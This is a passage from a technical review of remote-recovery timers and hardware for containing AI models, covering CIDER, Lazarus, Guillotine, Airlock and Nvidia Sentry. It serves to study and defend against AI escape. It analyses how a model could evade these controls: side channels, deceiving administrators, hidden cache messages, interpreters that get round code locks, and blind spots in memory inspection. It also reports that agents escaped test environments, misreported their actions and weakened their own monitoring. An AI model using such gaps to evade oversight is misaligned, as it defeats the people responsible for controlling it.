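Suppose the timer starts at one day and each DeferralTicket adds one day. The device hands in each ticket just before the timer runs out, so it never has much more than 24 hours left. It hands in a ticket at noon on Monday. Moments later, the administrator learns of a flaw and sets the server to stop issuing tickets. The device already has a BootTicket.

| Time | Software altered in storage | Approved but outdated software |
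|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | Runs on the last DeferralTicket | Runs on the last DeferralTicket |
| Tuesday noon | The timer resets the device. The fingerprint has changed, so gated boot rejects the BootTicket and gets the update | The timer resets the device. The BootTicket is valid, so the old software starts with a new one-day timer |
| Wednesday noon | The update is already running | The timer resets the device. No BootTicket remains, so gated boot gets the update |

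The altered software can run for up to one day, and the outdated software for up to two days plus the time needed to install the update. Malware that exists only in working memory does not change the fingerprint. Tuesday's reset removes it, but the flawed software restarts, and the attacker can break in again until Wednesday.

A shorter initial timer reduces this extra time. If T were one hour and tickets still lasted a day, the outdated software would run for up to 25 hours.

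The server also has to track how much time it has granted, because each ticket adds to the time left on the timer. A device that submitted a one-day ticket immediately after starting would have two days on its timer. The limits in the example would then be two days for altered software and three for outdated software.

### When an honest device loses contact

The timer resets the device whether the server refuses a ticket or the connection breaks. If the network in the example fails on Monday afternoon, an uncompromised device runs until noon on Tuesday, restarts using its BootTicket and runs until noon on Wednesday. If the network fails just before Tuesday's renewal, the device restarts almost immediately and runs for only one more day. Renewing earlier would prevent some of these restarts but would also give a compromised device more time.

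Once the BootTicket is gone, gated boot cannot get approval to start the ordinary software. This may not matter for an air-quality sensor that only sends readings to the server, which is useless offline. But a lift needs to keep working. For such devices, Xu and colleagues propose a safe mode, a second version of the software that a write latch protects from changes. It performs only offline tasks and can keep the network hardware off to prevent remote attacks. The lift would still carry passengers but would not send diagnostic reports. After a while, the device resets and tries to reach the server again.

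This approach assumes that interruptions are temporary. Xu and colleagues argue that network operators can usually detect and stop a long attack. They cite figures from the security company Symantec showing that fewer than 1% of network-layer flooding attacks in late 2015 lasted more than 24 hours. However, a flood of traffic is much easier to notice than an attacker altering a few messages.

### Building CIDER from existing parts

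Xu and colleagues built CIDER on three boards: the HummingBoard Edge (about $240), the Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 (about $35, plus $120 for a connection board), and the Nucleo-L476RG (about $15). No existing chip included an authenticated watchdog, so they programmed a separate microcontroller that costs less than $3 in volume. They estimated that a pair of simpler chips could serve the same purpose for under $1.

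The timer chip shares only two data wires and a reset wire with the main board, so it cannot read the main processor's memory or instructions. Its control program has 200 lines and relies on a separate 3,600-line cryptographic library. The library has been formally verified, meaning that a mathematical proof shows its code meets its specification.

The latches caused more difficulty because they depend on how each board handles resets. On the HummingBoard, software could reset the storage chip without resetting the processor. Malware could have used this to remove the write protection, so the researchers added a lock that opens only with a secret number. On the Raspberry Pi module, the storage chip's reset pin was not connected to any reset signal, so the protection stayed on even after a restart until the researchers soldered on a wire. They also added a $2.09 TPM to protect the device's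 secret.

The HummingBoard version has about 23,000 lines of code, including 2,700 for gated boot itself. Most of the rest sets up the hardware, handles storage and networking, or performs cryptography. Xu and colleagues do not claim that all this code is free of bugs, but they argue that attackers can exploit a bug only if they can influence the conditions in which the code runs. The start-up code begins from a clean state and rejects any stored ticket or update without a valid signature, so the verified library is its only complex part that handles data from an attacker.

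CIDER's effect on start-up time depended on the board and on whether the device had a BootTicket:

| Total start-up time, in seconds | HummingBoard | Raspberry Pi module | Nucleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CIDER | 0.98 | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| With a BootTicket | 1.25 | 1.73 | 4.35 |
| Without a BootTicket | 6.42 | 8.61 | 17.50 |
| With a 4-kilobyte update | 15.60 | 20.80 | 30.20 |

The Nucleo was slow even with a BootTicket because its small processor took several seconds to do the cryptography. Once the devices were running, CIDER slowed benchmark programs by 0.28% to 0.64% with a ticket fetched every minute, and by 0.09% to 0.16% with one fetched every five minutes. Common operating systems and applications ran normally in day-long tests with a ticket fetched every four hours.

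These tests covered compatibility and speed. The researchers did not report trials against live malware, so the case for CIDER's security rests on analysis of its design.

### Lazarus puts the timer inside the chip

A $3 timer chip may cost more than the device's main processor. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) avoids the extra chip by running the authenticated timer as a small program in TrustZone, on a type of microcontroller that costs between a few cents and a few dollars.

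Lazarus builds its timer on the chip's ordinary watchdog, which can wait a few minutes at most. Shortly before it expires, the watchdog interrupts the trusted program, which reduces a counter by one and renews the watchdog unless the counter has fallen below zero. With a one-minute watchdog, a counter set to ten gives the device about ten minutes before it resets. A valid ticket from the server sets the counter again. If untrusted software stopped the trusted program from running, nothing would renew the watchdog and the device would reset sooner.

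Lazarus also defends against malware that tries to make the device unusable. Malware could wear out flash memory by writing to it constantly, or put the chip into a sleep mode that stops the timer's clock. Untrusted software therefore has to go through the trusted program to write to flash or change the power mode. The trusted program limits the number of writes and blocks those sleep modes. If it detects misuse, it resets the device.

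A third improvement lets the owner update Lazarus itself. On this chip, the device's long-term identity depends partly on its start-up code, so an update would otherwise make the device unrecognisable to the server. Lazarus gives the device and server a shared secret, which the device uses after an update to prove that it is the same device.

The prototype took up 93 kilobytes of flash memory, about 14% of the total, and 8 kilobytes of working memory. It delayed start-up by about 1.4 seconds with a BootTicket and 3.4 seconds without one. Fetching a ticket every hour used about 0.01% of the processor's time.

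Lazarus costs less than CIDER but provides less isolation. Its timer and the programs that control flash and power run alongside untrusted software, separated from it only by TrustZone. Huber and colleagues point out that this trusted code holds no secrets, so a side channel would reveal nothing useful. But a flaw that let malware alter the timer's counter could prevent the reset, and they assume no such flaw exists.

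### When tickets fail to arrive

CIDER and Lazarus are both meant to recover a device no matter what an attacker does to its software. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann argue in *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) that neither achieves this. Al Atiiq's doctoral thesis, *Principles and Solutions for Improved Availability and Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), reprints the study with details of the tests.

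CIDER and Lazarus assume that any loss of contact will be short and easy to fix. They allow for attackers who alter messages, but they expect network operators to stop a prolonged attack. That assumption failed when Al Atiiq and Gehrmann showed that an attacker who controlled a router between the device and the server could spoil the tickets without cutting the connection, and needed neither access to the device nor a secret key. The device restarted every hour and did almost no useful work, although the attacker did not gain control of its software. Even an attack that operators end within 48 hours could last too long for a pacemaker or a nuclear reactor's controller.

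The second problem was a flaw in approved software. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann exploited a known memory-management bug in the version of FreeRTOS, a small operating system, that Lazarus ran. The bug disabled the device's network connection, so the device could not get tickets. The problem came back after every reset if the setting that caused it remained. The server could not distinguish this failure from an attack on the network, although the bug requires a software update and an attack requires a repair to the network.

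Al Atiiq and Gehrmann tested their attacks only on Lazarus, because CIDER's code is not public, and they modified Lazarus to expose the FreeRTOS bug. The demonstration application also made the first attack worse, because it waited forever after one failed exchange with the server. A device with the safe mode that Xu and colleagues proposed could have kept some functions running. The criticism of the guarantee still holds, because a server cannot make a device run new code if its messages never arrive intact.

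Al Atiiq and Gehrmann's repair adds two start-up modes. If the ordinary software fails to get a ticket, the device restarts in LZ_VERIFY, where a separate program tries to get one. If that program succeeds, the ordinary software is probably at fault, and the server can order an update. If it also fails, the network is probably at fault, and the device enters MIN_APP, a reduced mode that runs without tickets and periodically checks whether the server is reachable. In the prototype, MIN_APP read a sensor and stored the measurements.

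They would also drop the BootTicket. A signed certificate with each software version could confirm that the software is unaltered. The server could tell the device in its ticket replies when to restart and whether to seek fresh approval.

Under a simulated network attack, the repair raised availability from 1.66%, or about one minute per hour, to 99.95%. The 99.95% figure includes time in MIN_APP, so for much of that time the device was doing only a reduced job.

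The repair also had drawbacks. LZ_VERIFY did not fit into the chip's protected memory, so the prototype kept it in the unprotected part. Al Atiiq says a real product would have to protect it. MIN_APP also weakens the server's control, because the server can no longer stop the device by withholding tickets. Anyone who can interfere with the connection can push the device into this mode and keep it there. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann therefore call the result "best effort dominance". This is a sensible compromise for a pacemaker, but it would defeat a timer meant to restrain the device's own operator, who could switch the device to MIN_APP by unplugging the network.

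### Reporting what the software is doing

A server that grants tickets based on which software started may keep granting them to a program that an attacker has since hijacked. *Advanced System Resiliency Based on Virtualization Techniques for IoT Devices* (Röckl, Protsenko and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which several companies share one device, and each company's service runs in its own virtual machine with its own timer. Each ticket request includes information about what the virtual machine is currently doing. If this looks suspicious, the company's server can withhold the ticket, and the timer resets that virtual machine without disturbing the others.

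Each company has what Röckl and colleagues call weak dominance, because its control depends on the device operator's cooperation. The operator has strong dominance and can recover the whole device even if malware escapes from a virtual machine. However, the trusted software has about 600,000 lines of code, not counting the hypervisor, compared with 23,000 in CIDER. If an attacker compromised the trusted software, remote recovery would no longer work.

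Other researchers have tried to make trusted code run without waiting for a long timer to expire. *GAROTA* (2021) describes a microcontroller on which a chosen event, such as a timer signal or an incoming network message, always starts a trusted program, even if malware controls the rest of the software. If malware tries to interfere, the chip resets and runs the trusted program first.

*ACFA* (2023) builds on this idea to record the path that a program takes through its code and send the record to a remote server. The record could expose a hijacked program that still has valid DICE keys. But it crosses the same network as the tickets, so an attacker who controls the connection could still block it.

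## Guillotine, a design with separate cores for supervising an AI model

CIDER and Lazarus regain control of a device by restarting it, and they rely on an administrator to notice that something is wrong. Guillotine is a design for a supervisor that runs continuously beside a large AI model. It would check everything the model sends or receives and could pause the model's processors at any time. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) proposed it for models that could endanger humanity "by accident or malice" and presented it at the ACM Workshop on Hot Topics in Operating Systems, a venue for early and provocative ideas.

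The attacker in this design is the trained model itself, while it answers requests. It might study the software and hardware around it to find a way out, persuade a technician to change the hardware, or rewrite its own code to become more capable. Guillotine lets the model organise its own software on its assigned processors and controls those processors from outside.

### Hypervisor cores and model cores

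An ordinary hypervisor and the programs it supervises take turns running on the same cores. Each core's caches and branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which instructions come next, then hold traces of both. A model trying to escape could use these traces as a side channel to get information about the hypervisor that confines it.

Guillotine divides the computer's cores into model cores, which run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores, which run only the supervising software. The hypervisor cores are the secure core, while the model cores and the GPUs they use make up the main processor. Each group has its own memory and caches. Access is one-way, as in the Secure Heterogeneous Architecture for small embedded chips. Hypervisor cores control model cores over private buses, but no wire leads from a model core to the hypervisor's own memory.

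A hypervisor core can:

- pause a model core, run it one instruction at a time, or let it resume
- read and change the registers and memory of a paused model core
- set watchpoints, which flag any use of a chosen instruction or memory address
- lock the model core's memory so that the model cannot add or change executable code
- clear the model core's caches and other hidden state
- switch off a paused model core.

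Clearing hidden state erases messages that a model could leave for itself in the state of a cache, where an inspection of registers and memory would miss them.

Mickens and colleagues intend the lock on executable code to stop the model from improving itself while it runs. The lock would block new machine code, but an interpreter, such as Python's, treats a program as data, so a model with access to one could still write and run new programs.

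### How a request reaches a device

Suppose the model is answering a question and needs a document from a database elsewhere on the network. A model core has no connection to the network card, so the request takes a longer route:

1. The model core writes the request to a region of memory that it shares with the hypervisor cores. It uses a port, which is a permission to use one particular device and has its own address in that region.
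2. Writing to the port's address sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and can log it. If the request is reasonable, the hypervisor core operates the network card itself.
4. When the document arrives, the hypervisor core puts it in the shared region and interrupts the model core, which reads it.

The user's question also reached the model through a port, so the supervising software could have altered or blocked it first. If the model tries to overwhelm a hypervisor core with interrupts, a circuit limits how many get through. Mickens and colleagues also rule out giving supervised programs direct access to a device to save time, because the hypervisor would no longer see each request.

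This arrangement removes many side channels because the two groups of cores share no cache, branch predictor or execution unit whose state the model could measure. They still share the memory that carries requests, and the model can time the replies. If some requests take longer to check than others, the model could infer something about the checks from the timing.

The same separation keeps the supervising software small. An ordinary hypervisor divides memory among its guests, schedules them on each core and imitates hardware events for them. In Guillotine, the wiring divides the memory, the model doesn't share its cores, and software on those cores handles its own errors. Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*, a response from a company that sells hypervisors, treats this simplification as the most valuable idea in the proposal.

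Mickens and colleagues want engineers to formally verify the hypervisor, as others have done for small operating-system kernels such as seL4. The proof would cover only the hypervisor, so it would depend on the chip's wiring behaving as specified. Similarly, *Containment Verification* (2026) applies formal verification to a software layer between an AI and the outside world, but its guarantee excludes bugs in the operating system and hardware.

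### Six isolation levels

Guillotine can hold a model at any of six levels, each more restrictive than the one before:

| Level | What happens | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal checks | Nothing |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps fuller logs | A change of settings |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on for inspection | Restoring the ports |
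| Offline | All model and hypervisor cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnecting the cables |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the switches damage the cables | Replacing the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores and the equipment around them | Rebuilding the site |

The severed level is the most useful for an investigation because the hypervisor cores can still read the model's memory and send the model simulated replies. This level would also stop the model from starting new work on GPUs, since model cores reach them through ports. Going offline is safer but wipes the working memory that investigators would want to examine.

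The hypervisor software can move the system to a stricter level by itself but can never move it to a looser one. This rule gives the most protection at the offline level and stricter levels, where disconnected cables enforce the restrictions. At the probation and severed levels, the hypervisor software enforces the restrictions, so an attacker who had taken it over could ignore them without changing the level.

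### What seven administrators can do

Only people can relax the level. Seven administrators vote on changes from a control console, a computer with its own wires to the hypervisor cores. They vote through a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys. Relaxing the level takes five votes and tightening it takes three, whether or not the hypervisor has raised an alarm.

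Suppose the system is at the severed level and the model has convinced two administrators that it is harmless. Restoring its ports takes five votes, so they need three more. The other five administrators can tighten the level further, or restore the ports without those two if the inspection clears the model.

If the model deceives three administrators, they are still two votes short of releasing it, and the other four can tighten the level. But the three can now tighten the level themselves, and the other four are one vote short of reversing that decision, so the three could take a healthy system offline and keep it there.

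| Deceived administrators | Can they relax the level? | Can they tighten it? | Can they block the rest from tightening? | Can they block the rest from relaxing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To block a tightening, an attacker must leave fewer than three honest votes, which means deceiving 7 − 3 + 1 = 5 people. Relaxing the level also takes five votes, so the two attacks are equally difficult.

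The proposal requires three votes for every stricter level, including destruction of the data centre. Requiring more votes for the last two levels would reduce safety only slightly, as long as three votes could still cut the power. The higher threshold would matter only if the switches failed or the model had found some way to keep running.

The voting rule works best if administrators make mistakes independently. They may all read the same logs and alarms, in which case one convincing forgery could mislead five of them as easily as one.

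### When the heartbeat stops

The console and the hypervisor cores regularly send each other short messages called heartbeats. If either side fails to receive one, the system goes offline. This is a dead man's switch, like the reset timer in CIDER. The hypervisor also restarts into the offline level if it fails one of its internal checks or if the processor reports an unexpected hardware error.

Suppose a technician knocks the heartbeat cable loose. The model's cores and the hypervisor cores lose power, even though the model has done nothing wrong. Someone has to find the fault and reconnect the cables. Five administrators then have to vote to leave the offline level, because doing so counts as relaxing. At night, the length of the outage might depend mainly on how long it takes to reach five administrators.

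Guillotine has no equivalent of CIDER's BootTicket to make this kind of accident less harmful, and Mickens and colleagues don't say how often heartbeats should be sent or how many can be missed. These details would matter in a large service. If a service had 1,000 hypervisor cores and each lost its heartbeat by accident once in ten years, the service would have an outage about every four days if any single loss took it all down. Engineers could shut down only the affected machine or wait for several missed heartbeats, but waiting would give an escaping model more time.

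The console directs the switches that disconnect the cables. Mickens and colleagues also do not explain what would operate these switches if the console crashed, although the hypervisor cores could still power down the model cores.

### The cost of checking every request

Guillotine has no prototype, so nobody has measured how much going through the hypervisor cores would slow a model down. The closest measurements come from *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a system that researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft built for AI agents. It runs the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. Arm's hardware protections keep the two apart and shield both from the rest of the computer. The agent's machine can reach the outside only through a network-style connection and a file system, and the supervisor's machine operates both.

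On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, file access and short messages slowed by less than 15%. The connection's capacity for large transfers fell by 51–70% compared with a connection inside a single virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues found that this had a limited effect on typical agent tasks.

Airlock needs no new type of chip, but it isolates less than Guillotine would. Its virtual machines share a processor, so side channels remain possible. The host computer schedules them and could delay the supervisor. An agent would gain little from the delay, because the supervisor can't deliver the agent's requests while it isn't running.

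Airlock also keeps the user's passwords and access keys in the supervisor's machine. If the agent found an unsupervised route to the network, it would still lack the credentials to log in to the user's accounts.

### The accelerators do most of the work

Airlock's figures are for supervising an agent's files and messages. The agent usually queries a model running elsewhere. Guillotine would have to supervise the model's computation, which runs mostly on GPUs. The CPU cores mainly distribute requests, move data and manage the GPUs' memory.

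Guillotine treats a GPU as another device behind a port, so all GPU traffic passes through the hypervisor cores. Edera points out that this could create a serious bottleneck, because AI work needs very fast access to GPUs. Engineers could reduce the load by having the hypervisor check only the start of each large job, but it would then monitor less of what the model was doing.

The other difficulty is controlling computation inside the GPU. Mickens and colleagues write that hypervisor cores could examine each step of a model's computation and change its intermediate results. But they describe pausing, single-stepping and memory inspection for model cores, which are CPU cores, and do not specify matching controls inside the GPU, where most of the model's computation occurs.

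Later work at Princeton is relevant to part of this gap. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) designed circuits inside a GPU that slow an AI model, without stopping the chip, by restricting the GPU's fast on-chip memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, increasing the delay of one shared cache eightfold cut the speed of the calculations that generate a model's answer by 80%, but barely affected those that read the user's prompt. Shrinking the same cache to an eighth of its usual capacity slowed prompt reading much more than answer generation.

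The added circuitry uses fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, which is tiny for a GPU. A hypervisor core connected to such controls could slow a suspicious model while people investigated, a milder step than cutting off its ports. The model could still do harm, because a single damaging command can be short. Like Guillotine, the Princeton design needs something else to decide when to slow the model.

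### The detector is a black box

Guillotine's misbehaviour detector makes that decision. Mickens and colleagues describe what the detector would receive and what would happen after it reaches a verdict, but they treat the detector itself as a black box. They outline two kinds of methods it could use. One looks for patterns of activity inside the model that are linked to dangerous answers, then alters or stops the computation. The other screens only the model's prompts and outputs.

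The Guillotine paper acknowledges that the best method will depend on the model. Edera objects that a general-purpose containment system might therefore need new monitoring for every new type of AI.

An experiment with AI agents suggests how much depends on this missing part. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, built a checkpoint into an operating system's kernel that examines each request by an agent to use a tool, for example to read a file. Five of its six stages apply fixed rules, and the other uses a language model to judge whether the request is safe or dangerous. Son tested the checkpoint on 101 requests, 37 of them dangerous. It scored 0.789 with the language model and 0.357 without it, on a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of dangerous requests caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

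The language model took 358 milliseconds to judge a request, about 30,000 times as long as all the other stages together. The test set is small, but the results suggest a tradeoff for Guillotine. Simple rules judge requests poorly but are fast and suit a small, provable hypervisor, while a language model judges them better but is slow and large.

Guillotine's detector would also be very hard to prove correct, because nobody has an exact definition of malicious behaviour to test it against. Yet it is part of the hypervisor software and so belongs to the trusted computing base. If the detector misses an attack and no administrator notices, the model stays at the standard level instead of moving to a stricter one.

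Even perfect isolation would not prevent all harm. Edera notes that today's agents manage software projects and cloud servers, and that a model able to write convincing emails can influence events without escaping. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Airlock, which enforces the user's list of permitted actions but cannot determine why an agent takes one of them.

### From proposal to working hardware

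Guillotine would need new processors, because current chips can reserve some cores for a hypervisor but lack the separate memory systems and private control buses it requires. By October 2026, no prototype had appeared. SentinelOne's *A Sober Analysis of AI Impact* (2026), a summary of a conference talk by Mickens, still describes Guillotine as a design, and Mickens used the talk to invite collaborators. Nvidia's Sentry does not need a redesigned CPU, because it runs its monitor on a network processor separate from the main processor.

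The case for stronger isolation has gained support since the proposal appeared. Schneier's *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025) drew attention to it and summarised its premise as a lack of robust technical means to enforce AI safety policies. Some critics at the time dismissed the threat as science fiction, Mickens recalls in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' servers.

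Those incidents show that models can get past today's barriers, but not that separate cores would have stopped them. Anthropic attributed its case to human error involving a company that helped with the tests. A hypervisor core with the wrong settings would have let the same traffic through.

Mickens told the Harvard Gazette that a key challenge is making sure companies use such safeguards. Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, so the 2025 proposal calls for laws that require it for the riskiest models and reduce the legal liability of companies that comply. Before loading a model, the console would use remote attestation to confirm that the chips and hypervisor were genuine. Inspectors would visit to check the seals and switches and look for extra hardware that a model might have persuaded someone to install.

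## Nvidia Sentry, a monitor running on a separate network processor

Sentry, which Nvidia announced on 28 September 2026, supervises AI agents from a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor cores and memory. An agent's computer can reach the AI model only through this card, so Sentry can inspect each message and cut the connection.

In *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, Nvidia (2026) said it launched the platform because agents at several leading AI companies had broken out of their test environments, and some had misreported what they did. Other agents in 2026 weakened their own monitoring, which is harder to do when the monitor runs on another processor.

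### Where the agent, the model and the monitor run

An AI agent combines a model with an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions. The program describes the task to the model, receives an instruction such as "open this file", follows it and sends back the result. It repeats this until the task is finished.

Nvidia runs the model on Vera Rubin systems, the agent program on Vera CPUs, and Sentry on BlueField-4 DPUs (Pogorelec, 2026, *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*). The Vera CPU is therefore the main processor, and BlueField-4 is the secure core.

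The first barrier is software. OpenShell, an open-source program on the Vera CPU, treats every agent as untrusted. In *How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads at Scale*, Nvidia (2026) lists its four parts:

- The **sandbox** confines the agent and limits the files and processes it can use.
- The **supervisor** runs outside the sandbox. It checks outgoing requests and controls access to passwords and keys.
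- The **gateway** creates and removes sandboxes and manages their policies.
- The **policy prover** checks mathematically that a policy's permissions stay within a limit set by the organisation.

If a bank bars its agents from sending customer data outside its network, the prover could reject a team's policy that would allow it. The prover checks the permissions, not the code that enforces them.

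An agent that escaped the sandbox and took over the operating system might switch OpenShell off, as malware can switch off antivirus software. Sentry, the second barrier, runs in what Nvidia calls a separate trust domain, meaning hardware and software that the host computer cannot control.

### One request, from the sandbox to the model

Suppose a bank's agent is sorting complaints. It has just read one and needs the model's next instruction.

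1. The agent program puts the complaint and a record of its work so far into a request to the model.
2. OpenShell's supervisor checks the request against the agent's policy.
3. The request leaves the Vera CPU through BlueField-4, where a program called DOCA Tower receives it. Tower is a transparent proxy, which relays traffic without the sender having to address it. Nvidia built it on Envoy, an open-source proxy.
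4. Tower decrypts the request. The usual encryption for internet traffic, TLS, would hide the text from anything between the agent and the model, so Tower ends the agent's encrypted connection at BlueField-4.
5. Tower applies rules using Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine. A rule can depend on the state of the agent's computer as well as on the message. The bank might accept requests only from a container (a package holding a program and the files it needs) whose fingerprint is on an approved list.
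6. A specialised AI model can classify the request, either before it continues or from a copy.
7. BlueField-4 forwards the request or blocks it.

The model's reply also passes through Tower. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (Nvidia, 2026) describes the system, but the details of decryption, rules and classification come from an AI-generated summary on that page, which Nvidia warns may be incomplete.

If the classifier checks a request before it continues, the agent has to wait. Checking a copy instead avoids the delay, but the request may reach the model before the classifier finds a problem.

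These requests are much easier to interpret than the instruction timings that SecureCore used, because they describe in words what the agent has done and seen. However, the agent program writes them, so if an attacker hijacked that program, it could send false results to the model, and Tower would read them too. Sentry therefore also monitors the computer itself.

### Reading the host's memory from outside

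A component called DOCA Argus reads the computer's main memory through direct memory access, a standard feature that lets a device do this without involving the CPU. Argus has no software on the Vera CPU for malware to disable.

To a monitor outside the host, memory is a series of unlabelled bytes. To interpret them, according to Nvidia's *Advancing AI Infrastructure for Agentic AI with NVIDIA DOCA In-Silicon Security*, Argus first identifies which version of the Linux kernel the host is running. It then uses a memory map for that version to find the structures it needs, such as those that record running programs. It reads small pieces of memory at those locations and translates them into a description of the programs, their files and their network connections.

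Argus compares this description with what the operator expects. It checks the fingerprints of programs and libraries, and the commands that started them. Containers made from the same package should behave alike, so Argus also builds a profile of their normal behaviour. It records routine findings as events and reports likely threats as alerts. One such threat is a reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider control of the computer's command line.

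Argus reads memory while the host keeps working, and Nvidia says this does not slow AI workloads. One BlueField processor can monitor a whole computer.

A related service, DOCA Vault, uses Argus's findings to protect files. BlueField makes network storage look like a local drive, so the host's requests to open, read or write those files pass through the DPU. Vault checks which program made a request and can refuse it.

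### What quarantine stops and what it leaves running

According to Nvidia, Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. BlueField-4 controls the agent's connections, so quarantine blocks its input and output. The agent program cannot get its next instruction because it can no longer reach the model. It also loses any online tools and storage that it reached through the DPU.

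Cutting these connections does not halt the Vera CPU. A script the agent had already started would not need the model, so it could keep running until OpenShell or an administrator stopped it. The model would also keep serving other agents. Quarantine cannot recall an email the agent has sent or remove a program it has copied to another computer.

In *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*, Lacsina calls Sentry a "kill switch", a term Nvidia had rejected for its chips in 2025. Sentry's quarantine is milder than that term suggests. It leaves the host's memory intact, and BlueField-4 keeps a tamper-evident record of the agent's activity, both of which help investigators.

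People can intervene as well. Nvidia states that businesses can use a ServiceNow product, AI Passport, to revoke an agent's access within seconds.

If BlueField-4 fails completely, its agents lose access to the model, so they cannot carry on unsupervised. But if only the classifier crashes and the network circuits still work, BlueField-4 must either hold requests or let them through unclassified. If it holds them, one faulty program could stop every agent on the computer.

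### Nvidia's claims and the outside evidence

The case for Sentry depends mainly on Nvidia's claims that attackers who control the host cannot tamper with or bypass BlueField's policies, and that containment takes milliseconds. Independent reporting has repeated these claims without testing them. Pogorelec attributes the containment time to Nvidia, and Vellante (2026) bases the analysis in *Nvidia's scale-in play* on an interview with Gilad Shainer, the company's head of networking. As of early December 2026, no outside laboratory appears to have published a test of either claim.

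Even if the containment figure is accurate, it covers only the time after Sentry detects a violation. If detection takes an hour, the agent can do harm during that hour.

Nvidia cites a test by the cloud company CoreWeave, which found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading x86 processor, the type that Intel and AMD make. This result is useful to buyers but is not evidence about containment.

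### Availability and adoption

According to *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026), in August 2026 Nvidia introduced Scale-In, a set of networking products that expanded BlueField's security role. The September launch combined OpenShell with Sentry, and in October Nvidia added the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a blueprint for complete systems.

Nvidia described the blueprint as available on 21 October, but Pogorelec reported that hardware manufacturers and cloud providers were still building the infrastructure to run it. Nvidia had expected early availability of BlueField-4 in 2026, as part of Vera Rubin systems. The banks BBVA and Santander were exploring the blueprint.

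Adoption of OpenShell is clearer. On 1 December, Nvidia named CrowdStrike, Databricks, IBM, Palantir and other companies as adopters. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) reports that OpenShell is also coming to Perplexity's Portable Computer and ServiceNow's desktop agent. *英伟达推出 AI 智能体“安全带”，OpenShell 免费开放给行业* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that hundreds of organisations use OpenShell, including Anthropic.

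These figures do not show how many organisations use Sentry, because a company can install OpenShell on a computer without a BlueField-4. The agent then runs inside the sandbox but has no monitor on a separate processor.

### A large trusted computing base

BlueField-4 is separate from the main processor, but it runs a lot of software. Nvidia uses its 64-core CPU to manage policies, set up machines and collect monitoring data. Sentry adds a proxy, a rule engine and software to interpret the host's memory. Guillotine, by contrast, proposes a hypervisor small enough to verify formally.

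Like the security core in the Secure Heterogeneous Architecture, Sentry has to read data that an attacker can influence. The agent writes the requests that Tower reads, and the host's kernel fills the memory that Argus interprets. An intruder who exploited a bug in either program might read every decrypted request, change the rules or let a quarantined agent back onto the network.

Nvidia says that the host has no control over BlueField's software and that remote attestation can confirm what the DPU is running. These measures protect against direct tampering and unapproved software, but less well against attackers who hijack approved software.

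Nvidia's isolation software has failed before. In 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit that let programs escape from their containers (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory*). The flaw was not in BlueField, and it partly supports Sentry's design, because a program that escaped onto the host would still have to get past a monitor on another processor.

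### What memory inspection can miss

The host's kernel writes to the host's memory, so an attacker who controls the kernel can falsify that memory, which Nvidia calls "the authoritative source of truth for system activity". For example, some rootkits hide a program by removing it from the kernel's list of programs while it continues to run.

Sentry can detect some hidden programs because it compares the memory with network traffic. If a hidden program sent a request, the request would not match any program that Argus could detect. This comparison would miss a hidden program that did not use the network.

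Argus also needs the correct memory map. A kernel update can move the structures that Argus reads, so it might be unable to find them in a customised or very new kernel. Nvidia's description covers Linux on x86 and Arm processors, whereas the wider OpenShell architecture also supports Windows.

Nvidia describes the monitoring as continuous but does not state how often Argus reads each structure. A program that starts and finishes between two readings might leave little trace.

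Agents present a more basic difficulty because Argus's behaviour profiles rely on containers made from the same package acting alike. That is reasonable for a program that answers web requests, but Nvidia notes that agents may download code and build new tools as they work. Argus can flag the opening of a command shell as suspicious, but a coding agent may open shells hundreds of times a day. An operator who exempted the agent from this alert would get fewer false alarms but lose a useful warning sign.

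### Classifier errors at scale

Classifiers could help by judging what the agent is trying to do, but they will miss some attacks and cut off some agents doing legitimate work.

False alarms add up quickly, as they did in SecureCore. Nvidia says that a single rack of Vera CPUs can support more than 11,000 agents at once. If each agent made one request every ten seconds, they would send about 95 million requests a day. A classifier that wrongly flagged one request in 100,000 would then raise about 950 false alarms a day.

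Speed is also a constraint, since the language model in Son's checkpoint took 358 milliseconds per request. Nvidia reports that security companies have run their agent-safety models up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX system than on existing systems. A twentyfold gain would cut Son's delay to about 18 milliseconds, making it more practical to check requests before they continue. The judgements would become more accurate only if the operator used the extra speed to run a better classifier.

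The operator can also use fixed rules where a mistake would be serious, for example to bar an agent from the payments system. Enforcing such a rule does not require judging the agent's intentions. However, rules cannot cover every harmful use of a permitted tool, so the classifier must still assess the hardest cases.

### Routes around the monitored path

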